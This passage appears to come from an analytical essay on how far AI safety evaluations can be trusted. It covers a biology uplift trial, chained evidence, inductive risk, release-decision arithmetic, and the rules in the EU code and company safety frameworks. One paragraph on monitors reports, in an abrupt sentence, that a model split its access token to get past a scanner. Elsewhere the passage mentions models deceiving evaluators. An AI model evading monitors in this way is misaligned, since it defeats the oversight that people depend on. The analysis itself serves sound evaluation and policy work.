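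The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with language models completed them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was not significant, but the estimate is imprecise because so few people completed the tasks. The completion rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. A trial of this size would have had less than a 50% chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate.

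Other measures suggest that the models helped somewhat. In the cell task, 68.8% of people with language models succeeded, against 55.3% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed significance. People with language models also reached 21 of the 22 tracked steps at a higher rate. Hong and colleagues combined results from all the tasks and estimated that the models raise success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis only after seeing how few people finished.

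The participants' records suggest why knowledge did not lead to success. The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often suggested the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. A knowledge test also doesn't measure whether a novice can ask the right questions or physically do what the answers describe.

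The trial suggests that a model can score high on a knowledge test without greatly increasing what novices can do. But a developer who cites a low score to show that a model is safe has to assume that a low-scoring model could not help novices much. The trial did not test this assumption, because the researchers chose models that did well on biology benchmarks. They could test it by giving a third group a model that does badly on those benchmarks and seeing whether that group does any better than people with only the internet.

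The trial used models from mid-2025, which their developers have since replaced with more capable ones, so it doesn't show how much current models would help. Results from novices working alone for eight weeks may also be a poor guide to what a trained team could do in a year.

### Two sound results and an unsound chain

A developer often has to combine evaluations that different people carried out. One might show what a model can do, another how well people catch its mistakes. Reynolds argues that the combination may be unjustified even if each result is sound. If Warr(C) means that there is enough evidence for inference C, the principle is

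Warr(C₁) and Warr(C₂) do not together imply Warr(C₁ followed by C₂)

In one of Reynolds's invented examples, two correct results fail to show that a product's legal memos are reliable, even after lawyers review them. In the first result, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when the question supplies the relevant text. In the second, from a separate study, lawyers catch 99% of the fabricated citations in memos that the product drafts after searching a legal database. If the product's search missed a decisive case 20% of the time, a fifth of the finished memos would have a serious defect. Neither result would reveal it, because the benchmark never tested searching and the lawyers were looking only for invented citations.

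In this example the two studies measure different things, which a careful reader could discover by comparing their descriptions. A chain can also fail when the studies match. Let B be a system's benchmark score, D the quality of its draft and Z the quality of the memo after review. To predict Z from B, someone needs

P(Z | B) = Σ P(Z | D, B) × P(D | B)

where the sum runs over the possible qualities of the draft. A study of reviewers that averages over systems gives P(Z | D) instead of P(Z | D, B). The two are interchangeable if, once the quality of the draft is known, the benchmark score gives no further information about whether review will succeed. This may be false if better systems make mistakes that are harder to spot.

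The following figures are invented. Two systems each write 1,000 drafts, and reviewers look for defects:

| System | Defective drafts | Defects that reviewers catch | Defective memos after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low benchmark score | 300 | 294 (98%) | 6 |
| High benchmark score | 50 | 21 (42%) | 29 |
| Both | 350 | 315 (90%) | 35 |

Someone who applied the average catch rate of 90% to the system with the higher benchmark score would expect 5 defective memos but get 29. That system's final memos are also worse than the other system's.

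The same problem could arise when a developer relies on a monitor to catch a model's harmful actions. A monitor that caught 99% of an earlier model's attempts may catch a far smaller share of a new model's, even if the new model makes fewer attempts. OpenAI's model split its access token in two to get past a scanner.

Reynolds gives a longer example, also with invented results, in which an Ontario law firm considers using the product for two kinds of employment question. The firm tests 200 requests of each kind and has lawyers review every memo. It decides in advance to accept a use only if, after review, the 95% upper bound on the rate of serious defects is below 3% and no memo still contains a citation that can't be traced to a source.

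| Use | Defective memos after review | 95% bound on the defect rate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a termination clause is enforceable | 1 of 200 | At most 2.35% | Supported |
| The same, with irrelevant cases added to the search results | 2 of 200 | At most 3.11% | Unresolved |
| How much notice of dismissal is reasonable | 18 of 200 | At least 5.90% | Defeated |
| Either question, with a later version of the product | None tested | None | Unresolved |

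These results can justify a narrow use of the product, but they do not show that the benchmark predicted anything. The firm tested only one product, so the benchmark score was the same for all 400 requests and could not explain why some memos were defective and others were not. Reynolds says the local study replaces the benchmark as evidence, and that this is often better.

The law firm could sample its own files, but a developer usually can't assess dangerous skills this way when deciding whether to release a model, because nobody can sample the model's attempts to help with real attacks before release. The developer therefore has to rely on a chain and find evidence for each join as well as each link.

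### How much evidence is enough

The law firm chose its 3% limit by considering how much harm a defective memo would do; the benchmark did not supply it. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists cannot avoid choices like this. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how serious a mistake would be. For example, people should demand much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Inductive risk is the philosophical term for the chance of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one.

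Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and leave the decision to others. Rudner had anticipated this objection, arguing that settling on a probability also means accepting a claim on incomplete evidence.

Heather Douglas strengthened the reply in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) by showing how early such choices arise. In studies of whether the pollutant dioxin causes cancer in rats, pathologists disagreed about which tissue slides showed tumours. Someone had to classify the borderline slides before a probability could be calculated. Counting more of them as tumours made a false alarm more likely and a missed danger less likely. An evaluator makes the same kind of choice when deciding whether an ambiguous transcript shows deception.

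Douglas also limits the role of values. The consequences of a mistake can justify demanding more evidence, but they don't count as evidence themselves. For example, the expense of a delay is no reason to think that elicitation was adequate.

For a release decision, the argument can be put as a calculation. Let q be the probability that the model has the dangerous skill, L the cost of releasing it if it does, and D the cost of holding it back if it does not. Releasing the model has the lower expected cost if

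qL < (1 − q)D, which is the same as L/D < (1 − q)/q

The right side is the odds that the model lacks the skill. In the earlier calculation, with a prior of 0.7 for adequate elicitation, forty failures gave odds of about 3.3 to 1. If the elicitation method succeeded in the calibration study described earlier, these odds would rise to about 11, and if it failed, they would drop to about 1.4. Whether the developer should run the study first depends on L/D:

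| L/D | Decision without the study | Could the study change it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Release | No |
| 2 | Release | Yes, if the method fails |
| 8 | Hold back | Yes, if the method succeeds |
| 100 | Hold back | No |

Acting on an untested assumption can therefore be reasonable, but only if no likely test result would change the decision or the test would take more resources than it is worth. Unlike Wright's entitlement, this does not permit anyone to ignore the risk. In the last row, even certainty that elicitation was adequate would not justify release, since the odds would rise only to 20. The developer would need further tasks that a skilled model would be very unlikely to fail, or safeguards that reduce the harm.

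The calculation is less useful for dangers that nobody has thought of, because any value of q would be a guess. A developer can at least report the range of values of q over which its decision would stay the same, much as Manski's bounds show what follows without a disputed assumption. It can also favor reversible steps.

People may also disagree about L/D. A company that delays a model loses revenue, while much of the harm from a dangerous release would fall on others. So the company may find the evidence sufficient when the public, using the same q, would not.

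### Halting and making do

To judge for themselves, outsiders need to know what a developer has assumed. Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators require developers to publish and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, except where publication would alert attackers to new methods. Outside experts would review the justifications. A developer would have to stop development if its evaluations revealed an unacceptable danger, if it failed to list its assumptions, or if the reviewers found the justifications inadequate. For high-risk systems, the reviewers would have to be satisfied that the assumptions hold "with very high probability".

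Barnett and Thiergart's verdicts imply that no developer could currently meet this standard for models that might act dangerously on their own, so the proposal would mean a halt for such models until the science improves. A halt is reasonable if L/D is in the thousands and q is not tiny. Someone who thinks the harm would be recoverable, or that very few models have the skills to cause it, could accept all their claims about the assumptions and still reject the halt.

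Manheim, in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, is more worried that people will ignore evaluations. Manheim grants that scores are often contaminated, hard to compare and unclear in meaning, but thinks policymakers who wait for perfect evaluations will decide with no evidence. Even a bad evaluation gives some information, and the first data point is the most valuable. To use a result well, people need to know exactly what the evaluators did and what the result implies, and they need a framework for acting on it. Manheim says the first two are "currently a mess", while safety frameworks and regulation are slowly supplying the third.

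Barnett and Thiergart also want evaluations to continue when the assumptions behind them are weak, but they object to using the results as proof of safety. Manheim's case is strongest when an evaluation finds a danger, because a success shows that the model can do at least that much. A reassuring result helps only if people discount it properly. Suppose L/D is 8. Without any test, the odds that the model lacks the skill are even, so the developer holds the model back. The forty failures raise the odds to 3.3, which is still too low to justify release. But a developer who took the failures as proof that the model lacks the skill would release it and be worse off than with no test.

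Manheim's argument therefore depends on readers being able to see what an evaluation assumes, and Barnett and Thiergart want developers to publish those assumptions. Regulators could adopt that part of their proposal without the automatic halt.

### What developers have to state

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires signatories to send a report to the AI Office, which oversees these models for the Commission, before placing one of the most capable models on the EU market. The report must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable and describe the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It must also state the developer's assumptions about how people will use the model, and explain how the developer ran and scored its evaluations and elicited the model's abilities.

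The code requires evaluations to have internal and external validity. Internal validity means the results are as accurate as possible in the test setting. A developer might show this by using a large enough sample, keeping test questions out of training data and reading the transcripts. External validity means the results are a suitable proxy for the model's behaviour outside the test. A developer might show this by documenting how the test environment differs from real use. But even an accurate list of differences doesn't show how much they matter, such as whether they make the model lie more often in use than in the test.

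The code is stricter about elicitation. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the rule. Signatories must use at least state-of-the-art methods, minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model, and match the capabilities of the people who might misuse it. When they decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must also leave a safety margin in case elicitation fell short, but the code does not specify how large the margin should be.

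Signatories must include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If 10% of the transcripts contained a fault, such as a harness that stopped the model early, five samples would have a 41% chance of including a faulty one. If 1% did, the chance would be about 5%. The AI Office can ask for more samples, but it needs enough skilled staff to read them. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the experts who led the drafting recommended expanding the Office's AI safety unit to 100 people.

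The code covers Barnett and Thiergart's other assumptions less fully. Signatories must identify risks through a structured process and include open-ended testing that might reveal unexpected behaviour, but this cannot show that they have found every danger. They must also estimate when their models will reach the next level of risk and state the assumptions behind the estimate. Each developer sets and justifies its own criteria for acceptable risk. Development does not automatically stop if a developer cannot justify an assumption.

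Signing the code is voluntary, but CSET suggests that the code may still shape what people expect of developers elsewhere. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) offers more detailed guidance for evaluators on improving validity, including in studies of how much a model helps people.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assesses twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, notes that new laws increasingly use such documents to hold companies to account. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company's practices fit the Californian law and the EU code. OpenAI has also kept its older Preparedness Framework, and the new document acknowledges that the two may define catastrophic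 risk differently. Readers therefore have to check which definition a safety claim uses.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also leaves room for judgement about how much evidence is enough. A group of senior staff recommends which safeguards a model with a High capability needs before deployment, and the company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, subject to oversight by a board committee.

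Companies can also withdraw their commitments. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the Future of Life Institute urged Anthropic to reverse its retreat, in version 3.0 of its safety framework, from earlier promises to pause. It also asked Anthropic to replace qualitative thresholds with numerical ones tied to risk, which would let outsiders see how much risk the company is prepared to accept.
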